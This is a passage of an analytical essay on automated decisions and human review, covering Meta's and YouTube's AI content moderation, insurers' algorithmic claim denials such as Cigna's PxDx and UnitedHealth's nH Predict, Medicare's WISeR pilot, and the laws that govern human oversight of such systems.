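Software examines a post during or soon after upload. It computes a hash of each image or video, which is a short code that is the same for every copy of a file, and checks it against a list of hashes from known files. Classifiers then score the post against rules such as those on nudity, hate or fraud. The platform removes posts with very high scores without human review. Posts with middling scores can go into a queue for a human reviewer, and users add to the queue by reporting posts that the software passed. When the platform removes a post, it notifies the author, who can usually appeal.

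Large social media platforms receive too many posts for people to check each one. Facebook and Instagram had hundreds of billions of new pieces of content between July and September 2025, and Meta, which owns both, removed less than 1% of them, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). If the total was 200 billion, checking each one for ten seconds would take more than a million full-time staff over those three months.

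In the same reports, Meta said that more than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. About one removal in ten was therefore a mistake, although these mistakes made up less than 0.1% of everything posted. At that rate, there could still be up to 100 million wrong removals per 100 billion posts.

A higher confidence threshold reduces wrong removals but leaves more harmful posts up. Meta made a change of this kind in January 2025. It continued to use software to search for illegal and severe violations but relied more on user reports for the rest (*Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*, 2025). By the summer, it had cut mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

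Removals fell as well. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook removed 366 million pieces of spam in early 2025, half as many as in the previous quarter, and that its removals of hateful content were the lowest since 2018. As Social Media Today's *Meta Outlines Latest Data on Content Removals and Fake Accounts* points out, a company that removes far less will naturally make fewer mistakes. The number of mistakes is hard to interpret unless we also know how many violations the company missed.

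### YouTube's months without reviewers

In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, YouTube sent many of its reviewers home and announced that software would remove more videos without human review. York and McSherry (2026) recall in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that many platforms rapidly adopted automated moderation in those weeks. YouTube is a useful case because it publishes quarterly counts of its removals, appeals and reinstatements. The table uses these counts, taken from YouTube's enforcement reports.

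| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals that authors appealed | 166,000 (2.7%) | 325,000 (2.9%) |
| Videos restored after an appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% |

Removals nearly doubled and reinstatements nearly quadrupled. Authors appealed about as often as before, but they won twice as often.

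YouTube almost certainly made more than 161,000 mistakes, because nobody appealed 97% of the removals. Uploaders who had broken the rules had less reason to appeal, so the removals nobody appealed were probably correct more often than the appealed ones. But if only 5% of them were wrong, YouTube failed to restore more than 550,000 harmless videos.

This natural experiment has some flaws. People uploaded different things during a lockdown, and reviewers were already gone for the last two weeks of the first period. More importantly, YouTube changed its standards along with its staffing. It explained in August 2020 that, without its usual staff, it had to choose between removing too little and too much. It chose to remove too much, and accepted lower accuracy, particularly on child safety and violent extremism. The figures therefore reflect both the loss of reviewers and a deliberately lower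 threshold for removal. The two were hard to separate in practice, though, because someone or something still had to decide on the doubtful videos that reviewers used to judge.

In September 2020 YouTube began to bring reviewers back. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the *Financial Times* that machines could not be as precise as people. He also defended the software, which had removed more than half of the 11 million videos before any user had watched them, a speed human reviewers could not have matched.

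Facebook lost reviewers at the same time, but it acted on fewer posts about suicide and self-injury because it relied on people to judge them. It also could not always offer appeals. So whether removals rose or fell when a company lost reviewers depended on whether it trusted its software to act.

### Meta's turn to language models

York and McSherry work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which argued in 2020 that the pandemic automation had to be temporary. Meta intends its present change to last. The company is relying on large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. An older classifier learns a rule only from labelled examples, whereas a language model can also take the written rule as part of its input. This should make the language model quicker to adapt when the rule or the slang changes.

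Meta began by automating the easy cases. According to a May 2025 report carried by the public radio station WYSU (2025), Meta was using language models to screen out posts they classified as harmless, so that human reviewers could focus on likelier violations. In December, Meta announced that it would reduce human review over the next few years wherever it could easily automate the work.

The plan became more definite in March 2026, when Meta (2026) announced that it would rely less on outside companies for moderation. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied reviewers. Meta supported the plan with results from early tests:

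- The new systems caught 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had found before.
- They found twice as much sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes.
- User reports of accounts impersonating the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%.
- The systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta had previously covered about 80 languages.

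Meta promised that people would keep a key role in the most critical decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Its examples did not include appeals over the removal of a single post, which are far more common.

In June 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that language models had taken over about half of Meta's requests for human review. Meta wanted them to handle more than 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The report drew on four unnamed people, according to ifeng's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the change to 2025, but ifeng dates it to 2026, which fits better with Meta's statement in December 2025 that it was still testing the models.

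Software was already making most decisions, so the 50% is a share of requests for human review, the cases that software used to pass on to a person. Meta is cutting its review share for the items where older software was least reliable.

### What Meta saves

The *Financial Times*'s sources expected the change to save billions of dollars a year. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), they believed Meta was pushing it mainly to help pay for its AI investments. Meta denies that cost is the reason and cites quality instead.

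Meta was looking for savings. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a plan to have AI take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees. Executives considered shrinking many teams by up to 60%. Meta laid off 10% of its staff in May 2026. It cancelled a second round planned for November after employees revolted and internal data suggested that AI agents were not delivering the expected productivity gains. Meta confirmed the plan but declined to name the units involved, so the investigation is good evidence of the pressure inside the company but doesn't establish how many moderators lost their jobs.

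Some of those reviewers, employed by contractors in Kenya, earned $1.50 an hour, according to Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*. At that rate, a one-minute review would cost 2.5 cents in wages. If the software is wrong about 10% of the time and reviewers catch 80% of its mistakes, the break-even rule favours review whenever a mistake costs Meta more than about 31 cents. Wages are only part of what a contractor charges, and reviewers elsewhere earn more. If a review costs 25 cents, the threshold rises to about $3.

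Meta may fail to meet even these low standards, because the users who lose an account or see a scam bear most of the loss. Meta argues, however, that its software now outperforms the reviewers.

The rule also leaves out the benefit of sparing moderators from harm. The same Kenyan moderators described post-traumatic stress after watching extremely violent and explicit material, and some have taken Meta to court. Software can examine such images without anyone suffering for it, which seems to me the best reason to automate the worst categories even where accuracy stays the same.

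### How Meta measured accuracy

In a statement quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026), Meta said its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more actual violations. These are Meta's main figures, and both are averages. Ekonomichna Pravda's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом* describes the tests behind them as preliminary and dates the tests from March 2026.

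According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares a system's answers with those of its most experienced reviewers before letting it make real decisions, and deploys it only if it consistently does better than current methods. Presumably Meta treats the experienced reviewers' answers as correct and measures the system against its ordinary process. Meta gives no sample size, margin of error or results by language. It is also unclear which model produced the 13%, because Meta had been using Google's Gemini and then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark.

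The word "mistakes" could mean only wrong removals, or it could also include missed violations. If it means only wrong removals, and reviewers remove 100 posts, 90 of them correctly, the software would remove 99 posts correctly and 8.7 wrongly. Precision would rise from 90% to about 92%, which is a modest improvement.

Meta's later results are consistent with a gain of this size. Precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta also credited language models with reducing nudity and sexual activity from 0.10–0.11% of Facebook views to 0.07–0.08%. A general collapse in quality caused by automation should have shown up in these figures. However, they cover removals by every method, so they don't show the effect of replacing reviewers alone.

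Meta also evaluates its own moderation, and the results depend on who labels the posts. When it changed its reviewers' training in 2025, the measured amount of violating content rose in several categories, and Meta attributed most of the rise to the change in labels. Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that AI would help measure how common violating content is. If similar models remove posts and label the sample used for measurement, the results will not show any mistakes the models share.

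Heise online reports that Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. Cutting human work therefore also cuts the supply of new examples, as it does at the National Library of Medicine. This is a longer-term problem, especially because slang changes much faster than medical vocabulary.

### Reports from staff and outside groups

On 25 November 2026 the *Guardian* published interviews with Meta employees who described the change as a mess. Some moderation teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, and one employee had tried to contact several teams and found that they no longer existed. The employees told the newspaper that the software handled nuance poorly, especially outside English, and often removed posts that broke no rule. Earlier, one of the *Financial Times*'s sources had complained of too little oversight for such a fast rollout.

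These accounts come from a few anonymous people, some of whom may fear for their jobs, and none gives an error rate. Staff who handle complaints also see mostly the cases that went wrong. But they are well placed to know whether a team still exists and whether anyone answers when a user needs help, and Meta's averages cover neither.

Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The monthly rate was about six times that of 2025. The cases included takedowns in Brazil, Turkey, the European Union and the United States, often at politically sensitive moments. Arab 48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that, days before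 the second round of Brazil's election, Instagram restricted or removed accounts supporting President Lula.

The increase may be partly due to more reporting, because a group like this hears of more cases as it becomes better known. Some of the takedowns may have been correct, and Meta attributes most of those in Brazil to court orders and election rules. We can also infer almost nothing about the overall error rate on platforms this large from a few hundred cases. They are more useful as a list of places to look for errors.

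The employees could not always explain a removal. Arab 48 reports that language models work alongside older algorithms, and that thousands of constantly changing factors affect how the systems rank and classify posts. Some employees thought this obscurity helped Meta deflect attention from controversial political decisions. Meta denies that it enforces its rules according to users' politics. Outsiders have little chance of finding out who is right unless a reviewer made the decision and can explain it.

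### A better average with worse errors

Meta and its employees could both be right. In the invented example below, software makes 13% fewer mistakes than people overall, but nearly twice as many in the less common languages.

| | Decisions | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common languages | 900,000 | 90,000 (10%) | 67,500 (7.5%) |
| Other languages | 100,000 | 10,000 (10%) | 19,500 (19.5%) |
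| All | 1,000,000 | 100,000 (10%) | 87,000 (8.7%) |

The smaller a group's share of decisions, the less a rise in its error rate changes the overall rate. For example, if a political topic accounts for 1% of decisions and its error rate rises from 10% to 50%, the overall rate rises only from 10% to 10.4%.

Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to examine its moderation during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. The consultancy reported in 2022 that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. One cause was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Human review also contributed, because some Arabic posts went to reviewers who did not understand the dialect. A language model that handles many dialects might do better than those reviewers, so less common languages could also gain from automation,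 but confirming this would require results for each language.

Thousands of reviewers misread posts in different ways, but a faulty model or setting tends to repeat the same mistake on every similar post until someone notices. In late 2025 a bug at Meta briefly more than doubled the number of wrong removals. If a similar fault affects posts about an election in the week before the vote, the yearly average error rate will barely change.

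Measuring the gaps would take little staff time. To estimate an error rate of about 10% to within two percentage points, Meta would need people to re-check roughly 900 removals. Doing this for each of the 80 languages it covered before would take about 70,000 re-checks, or some 2,300 hours at two minutes each. Separate results for ten kinds of rule in every language would take ten times as long, which is still only about 13 people working for a year. Finding fluent reviewers in every language would be harder, especially after the company ends its contracts with the ones it has.

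Meta funds an Oversight Board, an outside panel that can overrule it on individual posts. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed Meta's new systems as a way to reach more violations, spare reviewers the worst material and improve moderation in neglected languages. They also urged Meta to publish its test results to show how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones.

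### What European law makes platforms disclose

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a platform that restricts a post to give the user a reason and say whether it used automated means. Large platforms must also send a record of each decision to a public database, marked as fully automated, partly automated or not automated. In their transparency reports, the largest platforms must estimate the accuracy of their automated systems for each official language of the EU. These estimates would show a difference in accuracy between German and Maltese, for example, but would not cover Arabic or Turkish, which are not official EU languages.

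The database is large but hard to use. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci studied the 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They compared the records with the platforms' transparency reports and found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent. X, formerly Twitter, had the most inconsistencies. Platforms also differed greatly in how they moderated. In its filing for Facebook, Meta (2024) warned that it could not always separate Facebook's data from that of its other services.

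A platform can fully automate a high share of its moderation decisions without being careless. If it deletes millions of identical spam messages, it will report a very high automated share even if people judge every doubtful political post. Judging the risk requires knowing the automated share for each kind of rule and how often people later reversed those decisions.

### Appeals as a late human check

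When software removes a post automatically, an appeal may be the first time a person sees the case. Reviewing appeals is an efficient use of staff time, because users who know they broke no rule are more likely to complain. In the spring of 2020, YouTube's reviewers corrected mistakes in nearly half of the 325,000 appealed removals. At five minutes each, those appeals would have taken about 50 full-time staff. Spending one minute on each of the 11.4 million removals would have taken about 365.

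An appeal helps only users who notice that their post was removed, understand how to object and think it worth the trouble. It does little about harmful posts that the software leaves up, because the people they harm may never see them. Appeals also come late, so a user may get an account back a week after the election for which it mattered most.

The need for appeals grows as human review shrinks. YouTube's appeals doubled in the quarter when it had the fewest reviewers, and in 2020 Facebook could not always offer appeals because it had too few staff. Meta employees told the *Guardian* that users affected by a wrong decision now had fewer ways to get it reversed, and that even people who knew someone at the company struggled to reach anyone who could help. Meta replied that users can still appeal.

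If appeals become slow or hopeless, users will file fewer of them and reviewers will reverse fewer decisions. A company that measures its accuracy by reversals would then record higher accuracy. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) partly guards against this by requiring qualified staff to supervise decisions on users' complaints, so platforms cannot leave them entirely to software. Users outside the EU depend mostly on what the company chooses to offer.

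### Files that nobody has opened

American law gives platforms a separate reason to keep people reviewing apparent images of child sexual abuse. Companies that find such images must report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes the reports to the police. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. The police can therefore generally look without a warrant at what someone at the company has already viewed, but they may need a warrant to open a file that only software has examined.

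In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four email attachments to the hashes of images that its employees had earlier identified as child sexual abuse. Google reported the attachments without anyone opening them. An investigator then opened them without a warrant, and used what he saw to obtain warrants for Wilson's email account and home. The government argued that he had only confirmed what Google already knew. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, disagreed because he had learned details that the match alone did not reveal.

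Courts elsewhere are divided. The Fifth Circuit in 2018 and the Sixth in 2020 allowed police to open files that matched a known hash, reasoning that the match made the contents virtually certain. The Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth on the main question in 2024, but let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. All of these cases involved copies of known images. The argument from certainty is weaker when a model flags a new image that no employee has seen, so automation beyond hash matching probably means police need a warrant more often.

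Police can still apply for a warrant, and the software's finding may well be enough to get one, but this takes time while a child may be in danger. Human review can therefore speed up the investigation even when the software was right, a benefit that the break-even rule omits.

The number of reports is large but manageable. Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2.6 million in the last quarter of 2025, up from more than 2 million in the quarter before. At one minute per report, about 85 full-time staff could view them all, though it would take more if many reports contain several files. This work is also among the most distressing in moderation, and the work people would most like to hand over to software.

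A person who views the files could also filter out useless reports. The Post Millennial quotes Benjamin Zwiebel, an agent with a New Mexico task force on internet crimes against children, who testified that many of Meta's tips were "just kind of junk". Each junk tip takes up an investigator's time, and if nobody at Meta has opened the file, the investigator may need a warrant to find out that it is worthless.

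## Deciding health insurance claims

Social media companies can mostly choose whether a person looks at a post before they remove it, but American health insurers have less choice. In many states, a doctor who works for the insurer must review a claim before the company can refuse it on medical grounds. Some insurers, however, have made this review so short that it can hardly affect the outcome.

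### How insurers decide

After treatment, the doctor or hospital sends the insurer a claim with codes for the diagnosis and the procedure. Software checks whether the patient is covered and whether the codes are valid. Most claims get no further review. If the treatment may not have been medically necessary, a nurse traditionally screens the claim and a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, decides it.

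Insurers require some treatments to be approved beforehand, which is called prior authorization. The doctor's office sends a request with the patient's records. According to AcademyHealth's *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026), insurers made nearly 53 million such decisions in 2024 in Medicare Advantage alone, or about 145,000 a day. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that many older Americans choose instead of the government's own Medicare. At ten minutes a decision, the work would occupy about 4,900 people full time. The patient usually has to wait for the answer, so automation shortens the wait as well as saving wages.

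Software that can only approve requests can achieve most of that saving. If it wrongly approves a request, the insurer pays for care that the patient did not need. That cost appears in the insurer's own accounts, which gives it a reason to look for such mistakes. The patient may suffer from a needless procedure, but at least one doctor thought it worthwhile. If software wrongly denies a request, the patient goes without the care or pays for it, while the insurer saves money and may never learn of the error. Under the break-even rule, a company that counts only its own losses would therefore check its approvals too much and its denials too little. This is a good reason for the law to require human supervision only for denials.

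### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a system that the insurer Cigna called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It used fixed rules, not machine learning. Cigna had drawn up a list of tests and procedures and the illnesses for which it would cover each one. Software compared the codes on each claim with the list and flagged mismatches. Medical directors then signed the denials in batches, without opening the patients' files.

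Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, which is two months of full-time work for about 70 doctors. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in that period, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed.

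The reviews had to be this short for the system to make money. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims than to review them. In 2014 it considered adding a test of the nervous system to the list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. If a doctor had properly reviewed each claim at a cost of $200, Cigna would have lost money on the change. The requirement to involve a doctor had protected patients from denials of small claims because doctors are expensive, and nominal review removed that protection.

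Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so no patient lost care. It also disputed that doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to explain what they did instead. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team developed the system, said it targeted care that was unnecessary or even harmful. Many of the denials may have been correct, but nobody outside Cigna knows how many were wrong.

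Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

### Predicting how long a patient needs care

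Unlike PxDx, nH Predict produces an estimate for each patient. naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, developed it to predict how long a patient leaving hospital will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. It does this by comparing the patient with earlier ones. If the prediction is a typical length of stay, roughly half of similar patients will need longer. The prediction may be useful for planning a discharge, but it would be a harsh limit on how much care the insurer pays for.

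The families of two patients who had died sued in 2023. They allege that the companies used nH Predict to deny care in breach of the patients' insurance agreements, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). A spokesperson for UnitedHealth's Optum division said that the tool is a guide to what care a patient may need and that the company does not use it to make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

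Both sides could be describing the same process, because a person can formally make every decision and still have little freedom to disagree with the prediction. STAT, a health news site, reported in 2023 that managers had told naviHealth's staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length. If so, a reviewer who overruled the software too often would have missed her target.

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance company, and two competitors. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% of requests in 2020 to 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Axios (2024) reported that the rate rose while the insurer was automating its process. The timing suggests that automation may have contributed, but the pandemic may have distorted the 2020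 figure. The rates also count requests for approval, whereas the lawsuit is largely about cases where the insurer stopped paying for stays it had already approved.

As of August 2026, the court hearing the lawsuit had not ruled on whether nH Predict had caused any wrongful denial. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract continue. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, granting all or part of the request in six of seven categories, according to Becker’s *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In May the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, postponed the deadlines for deciding whether the case can proceed on behalf of all affected members. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026)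 shows that the two sides were still arguing in August about whether the company could add a new defence.

### What successful appeals can tell us

The plaintiffs also claim that more than 90% of denials were overturned on appeal. Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model* repeats a similar claim as evidence that the software had a high error rate. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a member of Congress, reasoned similarly about PxDx in a letter that ProPublica quotes. She cited a reversal rate of about 80% for denied prior authorizations and wrote that if Cigna's commercial plans were similar, patients were probably paying for care that Cigna should have covered.

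Some of the denials may have been wrong, but the reversal rate cannot show how many. If an insurer denies 10,000 claims, patients appeal 500 of them, and the insurer reverses 400, the reversal rate is 80%. The table assumes that every appeal is decided correctly.

| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials in total | Error rate of all denials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 4.0% |
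| 10% | 1,350 | 13.5% |
| 50% | 5,150 | 51.5% |

As on YouTube, people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, which makes the reversal rate higher than the error rate. A doctor may also send new records with the appeal, so a reversal does not prove that the first decision was unreasonable given the evidence at the time. KFF, a health policy research organisation, adds that a Medicare Advantage insurer may give in to avoid an independent review, because losing there can hurt the plan's public rating.

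Other factors have the opposite effect. Someone who is seriously ill may be unable to appeal a plainly wrong denial, and the van Terheyden case shows that an insurer can also reject a good appeal. So few people appeal that the true error rate could lie anywhere in a wide range. PBS News Hour reported that insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2% of them.

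Auditors can avoid the problem by sampling denials at random. The inspector general of the US health department did this for Medicare Advantage in a 2022 report, which found that 13% of the sampled prior authorization denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics* summarises the report as finding that insurers routinely denied care that met the rules. An error rate of 13% is serious when a mistake can deprive a patient of treatment, but it is far below 80% or 90%. The sample came from a single week in 2019, so it does not measure the software that insurers use now.

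### Medicare's experiment with paid reviewers

The government's Medicare program had mostly avoided prior authorization until January 2026, when it began WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a six-year test in six states. One contractor in each state uses AI to review requests for 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections in the spine and skin substitutes for wounds. Some control was clearly needed. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* cites a government warning that spending on skin substitutes had risen nearly 700% in two years, which raised major concerns about fraud.

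The contractors earn money only when they deny. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), published by the agency that runs Medicare, gives the rule for a denied request:

payment = B × (1 − D) × 25% × Q

B is what Medicare typically spends on the service in that area. D is the share of claims for it that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, and Q is a quality score from 90% to 100%. If B is $1,000 and D is 10%, a contractor earns $225 for a denial if its quality score is 100%, and $202.50 if its score is 90%. It earns nothing for an approval.

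A contractor loses the payment if the doctor resubmits the request successfully within 120 days or wins an appeal. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that this encourages accurate decisions, since doctors may resubmit as often as they like and the contractor pays for every review. The argument has some merit, but it depends on doctors persisting. If half of them give up after a wrongful denial, the contractor still earns an average of $112.50 per wrongful denial, minus the cost of the reviews. CMS can also audit contractors, withhold payments and end contracts, and those threats probably matter more than the quality score. According to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, published in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, CMS's own actuary warned that contractors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

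Software may approve a request without human review. Before a request is denied on medical grounds, a licensed clinician must review it and confirm that it does not meet Medicare's criteria. The guide sets no minimum time for this review. A doctor who disagrees with a denial can resubmit the request and ask to speak to a clinician with expertise in the condition.

Software that can only approve requests can still influence denials. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports that the Texas contractor, Cohere Health, says it never uses its technology to deny care. Federal and company officials estimated that 62% of requests in Texas were approved on the first try. If clinicians see only the requests the software did not approve, they know it has already found something missing. That could bias them towards refusal, much as a "normal" tag seems to affect radiologists.

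The Ohio contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software would not be ready for the launch and proposed approving every request until it worked, according to records that EFF, the digital rights group, obtained by suing the government. Denying every request in the meantime would have cost Medicare less, but it would have been unacceptable because wrongly denying care is a different kind of error from wrongly approving it.

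The same records show that two contractors denied over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. One answer took 83 days when it should have taken three. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that CMS asked at least four of the six contractors for information or corrective plans. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) points out that the action against Virtix concerned lateness rather than the accuracy of its AI. A high denial rate does not prove error either, because CMS chose these services for their history of misuse.

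The best evidence so far is a research letter by Neprash and Barnett, summarised in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). They compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other services by 19.5%, relative to the earlier level. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of it may only be late, given the delays. The savings may also be small at first. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* found that skin substitutes account for most of the spending and that it has grown mainly because of rising prices, which a review of medical need does little to control.

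CMS plans to let a doctor skip review for a year or more after submitting at least ten requests and having 90% of them approved. During the exemption, the contractor may ask for the records of no more than ten of the doctor's claims a year. This is a sensible way to spend less time on requests that are unlikely to be wrong, but checking ten records is a weak audit. Even if all ten are in order, up to about a quarter of the doctor's claims could still break the rules.

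Neither CMS nor the contractors seem to have published how long clinicians spend on a denial or how often they overrule the software. EFF doubts that having a human reviewer is enough unless the reviewer has the time to evaluate a request and the authority to reject the AI's advice. In *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) call for stronger legal limits on automated government decisions.

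### What the law requires of the reviewer

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers to let software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must make those decisions after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so it would also apply to systems that use fixed rules, such as PxDx.

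SB 1120 should bar doctors from signing denials without opening the file. It does less to stop a doctor who opens each file for 20 seconds and always agrees with the software, because it sets no minimum time and no test of whether she considered what she saw. State regulators can inspect the software and its results, so enforcement depends on what they ask for. Relying on the law's wording alone is risky. When Cigna used PxDx, California already required a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims, and a former Cigna executive said that the company's lawyers had approved the system. SB 1120 also does not cover WISeR or most plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law governs those.

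Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, with extra limits for health data. The word "solely" seems to leave room for nominal review, since a company could add a signature and claim that a person had decided. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidance that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture does not count.

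The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a loan to a woman with a poor SCHUFA score. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The national court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case, and the judges considered this as well as the bank's formal role. By the same reasoning, a European insurer could not defend a tool like nH Predict just by calling it a guide if its staff nearly always followed the prediction. It remains unclear how much reliance is too much, and close agreement may also mean that the prediction is good.

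Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, understand their limits and override their output. It is unusual in naming automation bias, and the design must allow overseers to stay aware of it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to approve each decision or specifies how much time a reviewer should have.

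These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review. The list includes pricing health insurance and deciding on public benefits such as healthcare, but does not expressly mention deciding claims for a private insurer. Article 14 would probably cover a European version of WISeR, but probably not PxDx, because the Act does not count software as AI if it only follows rules written by people.

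### Telling real review from nominal review

The time spent on each case is the easiest evidence to collect about whether reviewers read the records. Cigna already gave its medical directors a monthly count of their PxDx cases. An average of 1.2 seconds per case is too short for anyone to have read them, but a longer time proves little, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

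Another measure is the override rate, the share of the machine's proposed denials that the reviewer overturns. It is closest to what the court considered in the SCHUFA case, but it is ambiguous. The invented example below shows four reviewers, each assigned 1,000 proposed denials.

| Reviewer | Proposed denials that are wrong | Denials she overturns | Wrong denials she catches |
|---|---|---|---|
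| Careful, with poor software | 100 | 80 | 80 (80%) |
| Careful, with good software | 10 | 8 | 8 (80%) |
| Overturns 8% at random, with poor software | 100 | 80 | 8 (8%) |
| Signs everything, with poor software | 100 | 0 | 0 (0%) |

The first and third reviewers have the same override rate, though one catches ten times as many errors as the other. The second overturns hardly anything but is as careful as the first. To interpret the rate, a regulator needs to know how often the software is wrong, which requires an audit sample reviewed by doctors who have not seen the software's answer.

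A regulator can measure the last column directly by seeding errors. It takes old requests that independent doctors agree the insurer should have approved, marks them for denial and mixes them into the reviewer's queue. The share of these denials that the reviewer overturns is an estimate of d in the break-even rule. With 200 such cases, a catch rate of 80% would be accurate to within about six percentage points. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 17 hours. Airports test their baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The seeded cases would also make errors more common, which may help reviewers notice the real ones.

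The test cases must look current, reviewers must not recognise them, and someone has to stop the false denials from reaching patients. Doctors will disagree about borderline requests, so only clear ones are suitable, and a reviewer who does well on those may do worse on harder cases. These problems are manageable, and the test would have exposed PxDx immediately, because doctors who never opened a file could not have overturned the denial of a claim whose justification was in the file.

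None of the three laws requires seeded errors. An insurer has little reason to use them voluntarily, because every wrongful denial that its reviewers miss saves it money unless the patient appeals. CMS is better placed to use them, since it already audits the WISeR contractors and could tie their pay to the share of seeded errors that their clinicians catch.

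## Finding military targets in surveillance data

Armed forces automate mainly to save time, rather than money as health insurers do, because a target may move or an enemy may fire first. A mistaken strike is also harder to put right than a wrongly refused insurance claim, which can be reversed on appeal.

### More video than analysts could watch

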